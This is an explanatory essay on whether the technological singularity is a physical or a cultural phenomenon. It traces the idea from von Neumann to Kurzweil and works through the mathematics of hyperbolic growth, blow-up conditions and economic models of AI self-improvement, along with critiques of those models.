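# Is the Technological Singularity a Physical Outcome or a Cultural Concept?

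## What people mean by a technological singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in the future at which technology changes so fast that the ordinary pattern of growth ends. In most versions, artificial intelligence (AI) drives the change, as AI systems become good enough at research to build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Some writers expect the event within years and others regard it as a myth. They disagree partly because mathematicians, physicists, novelists and company heads use the word "singularity" for different things.

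### The word in mathematics and physics

A mathematical singularity here means a point in time at which a growing quantity would pass every finite value. One example is 1 divided by the number of days left until noon on Friday. The quantity is 1 with a day left, 10 with a tenth of a day left, and 1,000 with a thousandth of a day left, and it exceeds any given number before noon. At noon the formula has no value, because division by zero is undefined.

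Physicists often meet singularities in their equations but seldom conclude that nature contains something infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that they usually take a singularity to mark where a model must break down and some behaviour it leaves out must take over. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, are a recent example. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the AI company OpenAI reported an AI-generated argument that these equations can reach a singularity in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which keeps a list of famous open problems, called the matter apparently settled, though its formal evaluation will take time. Even if the argument stands, physicists will not expect real water to move infinitely fast. The equations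 treat a fluid as continuous, but real fluids consist of molecules, so close enough to the singularity the equations would no longer describe any real fluid.

### Growth rates, doubling times and feedback loops

A growth rate is how much a quantity grows in a given time, as a share of its size at the start. A savings account that holds £100 and gains £7 in a year grows at 7% a year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to become twice as large, which at a steady 7% is about ten years. The next doubling also takes about ten years, although it adds £200 instead of £100. If the growth rate keeps rising, each doubling takes less time than the last.

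When growth is speeding up, "doubling time" is ambiguous. Li and colleagues distinguish three meanings and apply each to a model of AI progress with a doubling time of 4.5 months. If the figure means that progress at today's absolute pace, without compounding, would double the quantity in 4.5 months, the model reaches infinity after 11.5 months. If it means that today's percentage growth rate, held constant, would double the quantity in that time, the model reaches infinity after 16.7 months. If the quantity actually takes 4.5 months to double as growth accelerates, the model does so after 19 months. Li and colleagues stress that these numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts, but the results show that the choice of definition alone can move the date by several months.

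In a feedback loop, the result of a process becomes one of its causes. Rabbits produce rabbits, which produce more rabbits. Similarly, better AI systems add to the supply of research work, and that research produces better AI systems. AI doing some or all of the work of building better AI is usually called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly enough to include cases where people still do nearly everything and cases where the gains soon fade. This broad usage is useful because a feedback loop does not guarantee acceleration. An echo in a valley, for example, dies away because each return is weaker than the last.

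### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The mathematician John von Neumann is the earliest person known to have applied the word "singularity" to technology, but his remark survives only in a paraphrase by his friend Ulam (1958). In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. The paraphrase gives no date and does not mention AI. "Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, but Ulam does not say whether von Neumann had that meaning in mind. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann argued instead that the danger arose because the industrial revolution had used up the geographical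 and political room that had kept it safe. He added that this did not limit technological progress itself.

The statistician Irving John Good supplied the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century. His argument includes no growth rate or infinity, and it doesn't specify how much better each successor would be or how long it would take to build. He declined to speculate about the later machines, asking "who am I to guess what principles they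 will devise?"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with the idea of intelligent minds creating still more intelligent ones. In a 1983 essay, quoted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he wrote that the creation of intelligences greater than our own would bring a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but he allowed for several routes, including computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and improvements to the human brain. Once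 such minds drive progress, he argued, they will create still more intelligent minds on a still shorter timescale. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, whereas he thought von Neumann had still been thinking of normal progress.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to its largest audience with his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected the event in the mid-2040s, as a merger of human biology with technology. He based this on a supposed law of history, which Fisher and Severini (2025) summarise in *Making AI Inevitable*. According to this law, each technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but a steeper curve takes over, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would remain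 mathematically finite but become so extreme that the changes "appear to rupture the fabric of human history". When the writer Kevin Kelly criticised the argument, Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that he had never meant a point of infinity, and that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see.

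### Four claims under one name

Fisher and Severini report that by 2013 the researcher Anders Sandberg had counted nine overlapping theories of the singularity. Four claims are enough to determine whether the singularity is a physical outcome or a cultural concept, and none of the four authors above held all of them.

The infinity claim is the literal mathematical one, that some technological quantity, such as the ability of AI systems or the output of the economy, passes every finite value by a definite date. It has few defenders. Ord is not sure that anyone working on models of the intelligence explosion believes it, including those whose equations run to infinity. Chan and colleagues, whose model Li and colleagues take up, read "infinite progress in finite time" as the point where their own model fails. Nobody could confirm the claim by measurement, since instruments give only finite readings.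 It has to be assessed through mathematics, which can show which patterns of growth reach infinity, and physics, which can show what a finite stock of matter and energy permits. A physical limit would refute the claim without settling how much growth is possible below that limit. Ord points out that a curve heading for infinity might describe AI progress well across an enormous range of ability before the real process levelled off.

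The runaway claim, which derives from Good's argument, is that AI improves AI, with each round helping the next, until it reaches a level that is finite but far above human ability. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defended a probabilistic version, in which there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and, if it comes, a good chance that an intelligence explosion will then produce vastly superhuman AI. Measuring three quantities can help a great deal in assessing the claim: how much extra research a better system yields, how much harder the remaining improvements are to find, and how long each round takes. Signs of activity are weaker evidence. For example, OpenAI has published figures on how long its coding agents run for each day of human work, but Li and colleagues observe that these do not show how strongly AI progress speeds up further progress. Vinge described what would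 happen if the runaway never began. Hardware trends would level off because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work, though machines would still become very powerful.

The prediction claim is that people cannot foresee events beyond a certain point. Vinge's discarded models are one version of it. Kurzweil's event horizon is a milder version, since he wrote that seeing past it would be difficult but not impossible. The claim is as much about the limits of forecasters as about the power of machines, and it does not follow from the runaway claim. A person who cannot predict a single move of a strong chess program can still predict that the program will win. Predictions can also fail without a singularity. Ulam reports that most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics and battles of the Second World War were amazingly correct, but that von Neumann wrongly expected another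 calamity almost immediately afterwards.

Past forecasts would support the prediction claim if their errors grew, or their useful range shrank, as technology sped up. Vinge offered a small observation of this kind. When he began writing, his radical ideas took decades to become commonplace, but by 1993 the lead time seemed closer to eighteen months, though he admitted that he might simply be losing his imagination with age. Li and colleagues add a mathematical result about the date itself. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments, and more often as AI gets better. Even for an observer who knows every setting of the model, a forecast made a month before the explosion is as uncertain, relative to the time left, as one made a year before. This result holds for their model and doesn't cover life after the explosion, which was Vinge's concern.

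The cultural claim treats the singularity as a story or shared expectation whose content comes from culture. Fisher and Severini defend a form of this claim, arguing that the prominent disputes over whether AI will transform society are best understood as philosophical disagreements about how history and technology develop, and only secondarily as disagreements about the machines. Their strongest example is the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he generalized the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration", and he later predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. A similar expectation therefore existed before the electronic computer, and before there was any AI to explain it. Evidence for the cultural claim comes from texts, interviews and surveys, which can show where the expectation arose, how it spread, and whether believers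 revise it when technical results disappoint them.

The historian Michael Bess writes in *Appendix L* that Kurzweil's picture of a universe moving towards its purpose can be neither verified nor falsified, because a judge would need to stand outside history to see all of it. This is a fair objection to claims about cosmic purpose, but it does not apply to forecasts with dates. Vinge's forecast, for example, covers a period that ends in 2030, and anyone alive then can check it.

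### Why "physical or cultural" is several questions

Suppose a company hands the design of its AI systems over to the systems themselves. Progress runs at ten times its old pace for three years, goes far beyond human ability, and then flattens because chips and electricity run short. The runaway claim would then be true and the infinity claim false. Suppose also that the founders grew up on Vinge's novels, took the name and the expected order of events from them, and raised their money from investors who had read the same books. A historian with access to their letters could show all of this, and the cultural claim would be true as well. The historian's findings would not conflict with the measurements of progress, because they concern where the founders got their ideas.

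The real history has something of this mixture. Good remarked that people seldom made his point outside science fiction. His remark helps historians trace where the idea circulated, but it doesn't settle whether a machine can design a better machine. The cultural claim conflicts with the runaway claim only in its stronger form, that the singularity is only a story. Literary history alone cannot establish that stronger claim, which also needs evidence that the feedback loop is absent or too weak.

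Public statements by the heads of AI companies tend to combine the claims. Elon Musk said in February 2025 that humanity was on the event horizon of the singularity, and in June Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The takeoff is the runaway claim, which measurements of AI progress can test. The meaning of "event horizon" is less clear. For Kurzweil it was a limit on what people can foresee, while *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* uses it to mean a point of no return. These claims need different evidence, because people may be able to stop a process without being able to foresee its outcome, or the reverse.

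## How exponential growth differs from growth that reaches infinity

In mathematics, exponential growth means growth at a constant percentage rate, though in everyday speech "exponential" describes anything that grows very fast. A quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate is still finite on every future date. To reach infinity by a particular date, it would have to grow faster than exponentially.

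### One equation and three kinds of growth

Let A be the level of some technology, such as the ability of AI systems, and suppose that the speed of its growth depends only on the level it has already reached. Models of AI progress often write this as

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and the constant k scales that speed. The returns exponent, r, measures how strongly the current level of A speeds up further growth, and its value depends on how better tools and harder problems affect research. Doubling A doubles the speed if r is 1, less than doubles it if r is below 1, and more than doubles it if r is above 1.

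Dividing both sides by A^r and integrating gives the level at any time t. For every r except 1, and a starting level A0, the result is

A^(1−r) = A0^(1−r) + (1−r)kt

When r is below 1, the right side rises in a straight line for ever, and A also keeps growing but is finite at every date. A grows in a straight line if r is 0, and as the square of time if r is ½. When r is 1, the integration instead gives exponential growth, A = A0·e^(kt), where e is about 2.718.

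When r is above 1, it helps to turn the powers upside down:

1/A^(r−1) = 1/A0^(r−1) − (r−1)kt

Now the right side falls in a straight line, and it hits zero at the time

t* = 1/((r−1)kA0^(r−1))

As the fraction on the left shrinks to zero, A passes every finite value. This is hyperbolic growth, and t* is its mathematical singularity.

In this example, A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year, so A initially grows at 50% a year, compounded continuously. The table shows A for three values of r that differ by only a tenth.

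| Years | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 269 | 1,808 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 1,024 | about 22,000 | infinite |

Only the last column, where r is 1.1, reaches infinity, because its doublings keep getting faster. The first ten take ten years, the next ten take five, and the ten after that take two and a half. The sum 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … never exceeds 20, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. When r is 1, every ten doublings take about 13.9 years. When r is 0.9, the first ten take 20 years and the next ten take 40.

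Exponential growth also has no upper limit, so people easily confuse it with growth that reaches infinity. In the middle column, A passes a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros) after about 460 years. It eventually passes every larger number too, but there is no date by which it has passed them all. In the right-hand column, there is such a date, at 20 years. A passes a googol about six hundredths of a second before then, and passes every larger number in the time that remains.

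Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, give a starker example. A population of two initially grows at 2% a year, and its growth rate doubles each time the population doubles. The first doubling takes 34.65 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the singularity comes after 69.3 years. The growth rate in their example rises in jumps. If it rose smoothly, in proportion to the population, r would be 2 and the formula for t* would give 50 years. The way the growth rate rises can therefore greatly change the date of the singularity without removing it.

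The date also depends heavily on r when r is close to 1. In the worked example, an r of 1.2 would bring the singularity forward from 20 years to 10, and an r of 1.01 would delay it to 200. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) likewise wrote in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that the singularity comes later as the exponent falls towards 1, but disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1. He said he was surprised that just raising the exponent from 1 to 2 had produced a singularity at all.

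A pure exponential curve, by contrast, has no special date at which growth takes off. This is true even though Kurzweil wrote, in The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, that exponential growth starts almost imperceptibly and then "explodes with unexpected fury". Someone who started reading the middle column 13.9 years later would see the same curve with every number about a thousand times larger, so anyone who wants a date from it has to choose a threshold.

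Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, defines two singularities. In the weak one, machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and in the strong one it approaches infinity in finite time. He prefers the strong definition for modelling because it needs no agreed threshold. This makes the mathematics cleaner, but it defines the event by something he accepts cannot physically happen.

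### The blow-up condition

The power law kA^r is a convenient way to connect level and speed, but nothing guarantees that a real technology follows it. Ord therefore replaces it with dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays above zero. (If f fell to zero at some level, A would stop there.) He then adds up the time the climb takes. When A rises at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a mile at 50 miles an hour takes a fiftieth of an hour. The whole climb from A0 to infinity takes

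t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

Ord's blow-up condition is that this integral converges, which means that A reaches infinity after a finite time, at t*. Otherwise, A is finite at every date. For the power law, the integral converges only when r is above 1, and it then gives the formula for t* already stated.

*A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (2010) names the condition after its author, Osgood, and *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) treats it as well known. Ord applies it to models of AI progress, where the usual power law had made it seem that all super-exponential growth must end in a singularity.

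A crosses any finite range in a finite time, so whether it reaches infinity depends only on how f behaves as A grows without limit. Changing f at every level below a trillion, while keeping it above zero, would not affect the answer. The claim that A reaches infinity is therefore about levels of technology far beyond any that people have observed, and measurements of progress so far can neither confirm it nor rule it out without an assumption about the shape of f.

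Two simpler tests settle some cases. According to *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017), a singularity requires f(A)/A to grow without limit, at least if f does not swing up and down too wildly. A singularity is guaranteed if f grows at least as fast as A raised to some fixed power above 1, even A^1.001. Neither test settles the case of functions that outgrow A but grow more slowly than every such power.

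Ord's main example from this gap is f(A) = A·log(A), using the natural logarithm. It is easiest to solve by tracking log(A). The speed of log(A) is the speed of A divided by A, which here is log(A). Since log(A) grows at a speed equal to its own size, it grows exponentially, and A is e raised to that exponential. This gives A = A0^(e^t), where A0 is the starting level. A0 must be above 1 for A to grow, since the logarithm of 1 is zero.

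Mathematicians call this double-exponential growth. Its percentage growth rate rises without limit, so it is super-exponential, but A is finite at every date. The blow-up integral gives the same result, because the time needed to reach a level A grows as log(log(A)), which rises extremely slowly but has no upper limit. Ord tabulates many such functions. The selection below omits constants and shows how A behaves in the long run, or near t* if the function has one.

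| f(A) | A(t) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| constant | t | finite at every date (linear) |
| √A | t² | finite at every date (quadratic) |
| A | e^t | finite at every date (exponential) |
| A·log(A) | e^(e^t) | finite at every date (double exponential) |
| A·(log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | infinite at t* |
| A^1.001 | 1/(t* − t)^1000 | infinite at t* (hyperbolic) |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | infinite at t* (hyperbolic) |
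| e^A | −log(t* − t) | infinite at t* |

Economists make the same distinction under other names. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, follow Aghion and colleagues in distinguishing a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound over time, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Double-exponential growth is Type I and hyperbolic growth is Type II. A rising growth rate alone does not imply a Type II explosion. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time.

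A curve that reaches infinity can also be lower than one that doesn't until just before it gets there. Moravec used a variant, A·(1 + log A), that can start from a level of 1. With k again at 0.5 a year, A has 65 digits after ten years, when the hyperbola with r = 1.1 has reached only 1,024. The hyperbola overtakes it after just under 20 years, when A has more than 9,500 digits, in an instant too short for any clock to register. In the last row of the table, where f(A) is e^A, A reaches infinity at a definite date but is only about 14 when a millionth of a unit of time remains. A real process that broke down at that point would never have reached a large value.

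### The 2003 exchange between Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec

Kurzweil discussed these alternatives with Vinge and Moravec in a 2003 exchange called *Singularity Math Trialogue*, long before Ord considered them. Ord came across the exchange after working out the A·log(A) case himself. According to Ord, Kurzweil found A·log(A) more plausible than any power of A above 1 because it avoids a vertical asymptote. Kurzweil could not see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". He also thought that double-exponential growth was already visible in the long-run data.

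The form A·log(A) could arise if A is the number of AI researchers at work and each contributes in proportion to log(A), because researchers benefit slightly from one another's results. Together they would then contribute A·log(A). Ord reports that Kurzweil justified the form in the same way. Ord finds it plausible but fragile, since duplicated work or a growing shortage of easy ideas could push the exponent below 1.

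In Moravec's calculations, a small change can bring the singularity back. Squaring the factor (1 + log A) does so, at t = 1 in his example. Adding a further factor, the logarithm of a logarithm, gives a triple exponential with no singularity, but raising that last factor to any power above 1 brings the singularity back. Moravec kept adding logarithms and wondered whether the pattern led to a function "only infinitesimally away from triggering a singularity". In this simple setting, growth is super-exponential but never infinite only in a very narrow range of cases, though Ord argues that the range becomes much wider once a model allows for the time that each round of improvement takes.

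Kurzweil's argument that the world is finite is a weak reason for choosing A·log(A). A double exponential never becomes infinite, but it quickly passes every finite limit. If the world can hold only so much knowledge or computation, a quantity with thousands of digits is as impossible as an infinite one. Even a plain exponential would eventually exceed the limit. The argument therefore rules out hyperbolic growth up to t*, but it also rules out double-exponential and exponential growth that continue forever. It gives no reason to expect any one of the three before the limit is reached. Which one occurs depends on how improvements feed into further improvements.

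### Ceilings and logistic growth

The simplest way to add a limit is the logistic equation. It takes exponential growth and subtracts a drag that is tiny at first:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling on A. While A is far below K, the second term hardly matters and growth looks exponential. When A equals K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. Sornette and Cauwels give the example of sheep, which settlers introduced to Tasmania around 1800. Food was practically unlimited while there were few sheep, but as the flock grew, competition for grass slowed the increase until the population stabilized.

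If A starts at 1, k is 0.5 a year and the ceiling is 1,000, the logistic and exponential curves are almost the same for the first few years, even though the logistic curve later levels off. After five years, the logistic curve reaches 12.0 and the exponential reaches 12.2. After ten years, they reach 129 and 148, respectively. After twenty, they reach 957 and about 22,000.

The curve is steepest halfway up, which in this example means a level of 500 after 13.8 years. Some people have called this point a "singularity", although nothing becomes infinite there. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection of responses from the late 1990s, the writer Damien Broderick reports that one of the meanings Sandberg distinguished was the "Inflexion Point", where the huge S-shaped curve of progress begins to slow.

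Another contributor to the collection remarked that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that some resistance always exists. This is true only if the resistance grows fast enough. If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity at t = 1. Subtracting a resistance of A/2 from the growth rate only delays the singularity to about t = 1.39, because A² grows faster than A/2. A resistance proportional to A³ would outgrow A² and keep A finite. Knowing that some resistance always exists is therefore not enough to tell which case applies to a given technology.

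A logistic equation can produce a singularity if its ceiling rises fast enough. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) starts from a logistic equation for the human population but lets the carrying capacity rise as people develop farming, fossil fuels, vaccines and other technology. In this version, the growth rate is proportional to the carrying capacity minus the population. If the capacity grows in proportion to the population raised to a power greater than 1, that difference grows too, and the equation becomes hyperbolic, with the population reaching infinity in a finite time.

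This result depends on how the model measures room for growth. In the earlier logistic equation, the growth rate depends on the *share* of the ceiling that remains free, so it can never exceed k. Even if the ceiling kept rising ahead of A, A would grow exponentially at most. A rising ceiling leads to a singularity only if it also makes growth faster, as it would if better farming increased the birth rate as well as making space for more people.

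### How a model that predicts infinity can still be accurate

Suppose that a technology follows the hyperbola with r = 1.1 from the worked example, but its speed of growth is multiplied by (1 − A/1,000,000). Growth then slows as A nears a ceiling of one million, so A can never become infinite. It still reaches 10,000 after about 12 years, only three days later than it would without the ceiling. The exponential with the same start also stays finite, but it gives only about 410 at that time, which is too low by a factor of 24.

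The ceiling has a noticeable effect later. A reaches half a million at about 15 years, and by 20 years, when the simple hyperbola gives infinity, it has levelled off just below one million. The hyperbola described a 10,000-fold increase very well but was useless for predicting what followed. Ord would count such a model as successful if it fitted a substantial stretch of progress better than equally simple alternatives and explained why growth was speeding up. The fit alone would not be enough, because a curve can match past data without reflecting what caused the growth.

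The range of validity can also have a lower limit. In Kendiukhov's model, human engineers improve AI at an exponential rate until it matches them, after which AI does the engineering and growth becomes hyperbolic with an r of 2. In his illustration, processor performance doubles every 18 months and humans start 100 times ahead of AI. The exponential phase then lasts about ten years, and the singularity follows about 2.2 years later. Because the first phase is exponential, a tenfold error in the estimate of the human lead shifts the date by less than five years. These figures rest on the crude assumption that processor speed measures intelligence. The model's structure is more instructive than its dates, because the hyperbolic part does not apply for the first ten years.

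Sometimes a visible event happens at the point where such a model breaks down. Sornette and Cauwels describe a drop of water hanging from a tap. As the neck of the drop gets thinner, the stress on it increases, which makes the neck thin faster. The equations reach a singularity in finite time, and at about that moment the neck breaks and the drop falls.

Sornette and Cauwels apply the same reasoning to financial bubbles, in which rising prices attract buyers who push prices higher. An exponential fitted to Bitcoin's price up to its fall in late November 2013 gave an average growth rate of almost 700% a year. This was much too high for most of the period and too low at the end, whereas a hyperbola captured the acceleration. They published this fit after the fall, so it is weak evidence that the method can predict. A better test came in June 2005, when Sornette and a colleague warned that the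 US housing market would change radically by mid-2006. House prices peaked early in 2006. The successful warning is impressive, but judging the method would also require counting its false alarms.

Even a good fit of this kind doesn't show what happens after t*, because the equation has no solution there. The quantity could crash, level off or return to slower growth. The fit also doesn't give the date of the change. Sornette and Cauwels expect the change slightly before t*, but the gap depends on where the limit lies. In the example with a ceiling of one million, growth was already slowing sharply five years before t*. With a ceiling of one trillion, the hyperbola would have remained a good approximation for more than three years longer.

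## The feedback loop that is supposed to drive the growth

The returns exponent, r, determines which kind of growth a technology follows, but the equation doesn't predict the value of r. Any reason to expect a particular value has to come from the feedback loop, in which better AI does more or better research on AI. Philosophers have treated this loop as a chain of premises, and economists have written equations for it whose terms researchers can try to measure.

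### Good's inference and Chalmers's premises

Ord points out that Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on an unstated step, that the process can repeat, with the first machine designing a better one, that one designing a third, and so on. Repetition alone does not produce an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the successor designs one 5% more intelligent than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine then improves on its designer, as Good expected, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

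The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a stricter form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His first premise is that people will build AI as intelligent as a human. The second is that human-level AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, because people will be able to improve whatever method produced it. The third is that this more intelligent AI will lead to AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Each premise assumes that no obstacle, such as a disaster or a decision to stop, prevents the development it describes.

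The third premise contains the feedback loop. Chalmers supports it with a "proportionality thesis": a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the machine it designs will be at least 10% more intelligent than it is. Because the gain never falls below 10%, intelligence grows more than 1,000-fold after 73 such steps. The thesis does not include a timescale. The 73 steps would take 73 years at one step a year, or about 17 months at one step a week.

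Chalmers gives only a brief reason for the thesis. He expects a 10% gain in the relevant abilities to bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%. As an example, he suggests that Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, had a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person, but that the difference in what they designed was enormous, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

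### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. The hypothesis he attacks requires intelligence to grow exponentially or hyperbolically until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad considers such sustained growth improbable from the outset, so he asks for strong evidence that it will occur, not just that it is physically possible.

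The Turing example falls well short of this standard. It is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and cannot show that returns will stay high through dozens of later rounds. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and his machines had no obvious ability to design anything. These criticisms are convincing, but they only remove one argument for proportionality and do not show that the returns are low.

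Thorstad also examines the more detailed argument in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom calculates the speed of progress by dividing the design effort going into AI by its "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth, with an r of 2, by assuming that difficulty falls as intelligence rises. He bases this on the steady doubling of computing capacity, which he treats as the result of roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, and that doubling a computer's capacity does not double its intelligence.

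On the second point, Thorstad observes that the best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he finds implausible. He also cites research by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

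Ord's discussion of measurement weakens the chess and Go part of this evidence. Players' strength in these games is usually measured by Elo rating, which is a logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning. When a program's Elo rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore rise exponentially. Nobody has established which scale corresponds to intelligence. This is also a problem for Chalmers, because "10% more intelligent" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale.

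### The economists' version of the loop

Economists can avoid much of this problem by counting research work instead of measuring intelligence. Several recent models of AI progress start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, and it is lower when people working at the same time repeat one another's experiments or spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers increases useful work by only 62%. The exponent β (beta) is above zero and accounts for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances.

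With a fixed number of human researchers, the power of A on the right-hand side is 1 − β. This is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. To keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate, society has to employ more and more researchers. Jones suggested that the number of researchers rose historically because better technology supported a growing population.

AI changes the result if it can take over the research. Let C be the amount of computing hardware available to run AI researchers, and let A be the efficiency of the AI software, meaning how much research work it does on each unit of hardware. The supply of research labour is then

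L = CA

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ·A^(1−β) = δC^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If the amount of hardware is fixed, δC^λ is a constant, which can be called k. The equation then has the familiar form dA/dt = kA^r, with

r = 1 + λ − β

Growth therefore accelerates, and in this model reaches infinity, when λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, doubling the software's efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same hardware, and together they do 62% more useful work. The remaining ideas are also harder to find, which by itself would cut the percentage growth rate by 29%. The net effect is that the growth rate rises by 15%, and r is 1.2. If β were 0.9 instead, each doubling would lower the growth rate by 13%, and progress would slow down even though AI was doing all the research. The r of 2 in Kendiukhov's model corresponds to no duplicated effort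 and no increase in difficulty.

The A in this derivation does not measure intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because the AI researchers become more numerous but not necessarily cleverer. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also research how to make itself more intelligent, and presumably would where that was more effective.

Counting researchers in this way assumes that enough weak researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrates the problem with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If only the total quantity of labour mattered, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Likewise, a million copies of a mediocre AI researcher may be unable to do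 what one excellent researcher can.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish near the surface are caught first, leaving those that are deeper and warier. He argues that the remaining research problems are harder no matter who works on them, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the difficulty. Even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

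His main evidence about computing comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues studied Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18. The industry kept up the doubling only by putting far more labour and capital into research.

This is clear evidence that β is above zero. The loop, however, depends on the size of β relative to λ, which the same figures let us estimate roughly. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors doubled about 21.5 times in the period, while the 18-fold increase in research effort is only about 4.2 doublings. For the growth rate to have stayed constant, the extra research must have just cancelled the extra difficulty, so λ was about five times as large as β. If every improvement in chips had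 also enlarged the research workforce in proportion, progress would have accelerated strongly.

Thorstad's point about compounding therefore has to be weighed against growth in the workforce. Over those 21.5 doublings, the effort needed for the next doubling compounded to an 18-fold increase, but a workforce that doubled with each doubling of transistors would have grown about three million-fold.

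The calculation shows that diminishing returns of the size Bloom and colleagues found are not enough to stop the loop. Thorstad's case against the loop depends more on his claim that extra computing power yields much less than proportionate gains in useful research. The calculation does not mean that chips were ever close to an explosion, because people did the research, and their number did not depend on how many transistors fitted on a chip. Factories, money and energy would also have had to keep pace.

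Research in other fields has been less productive. Thorstad reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States for each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. In agriculture, developed countries raised their research spending by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Returns on AI software research may follow the pattern of drugs and crops rather than that of chips.

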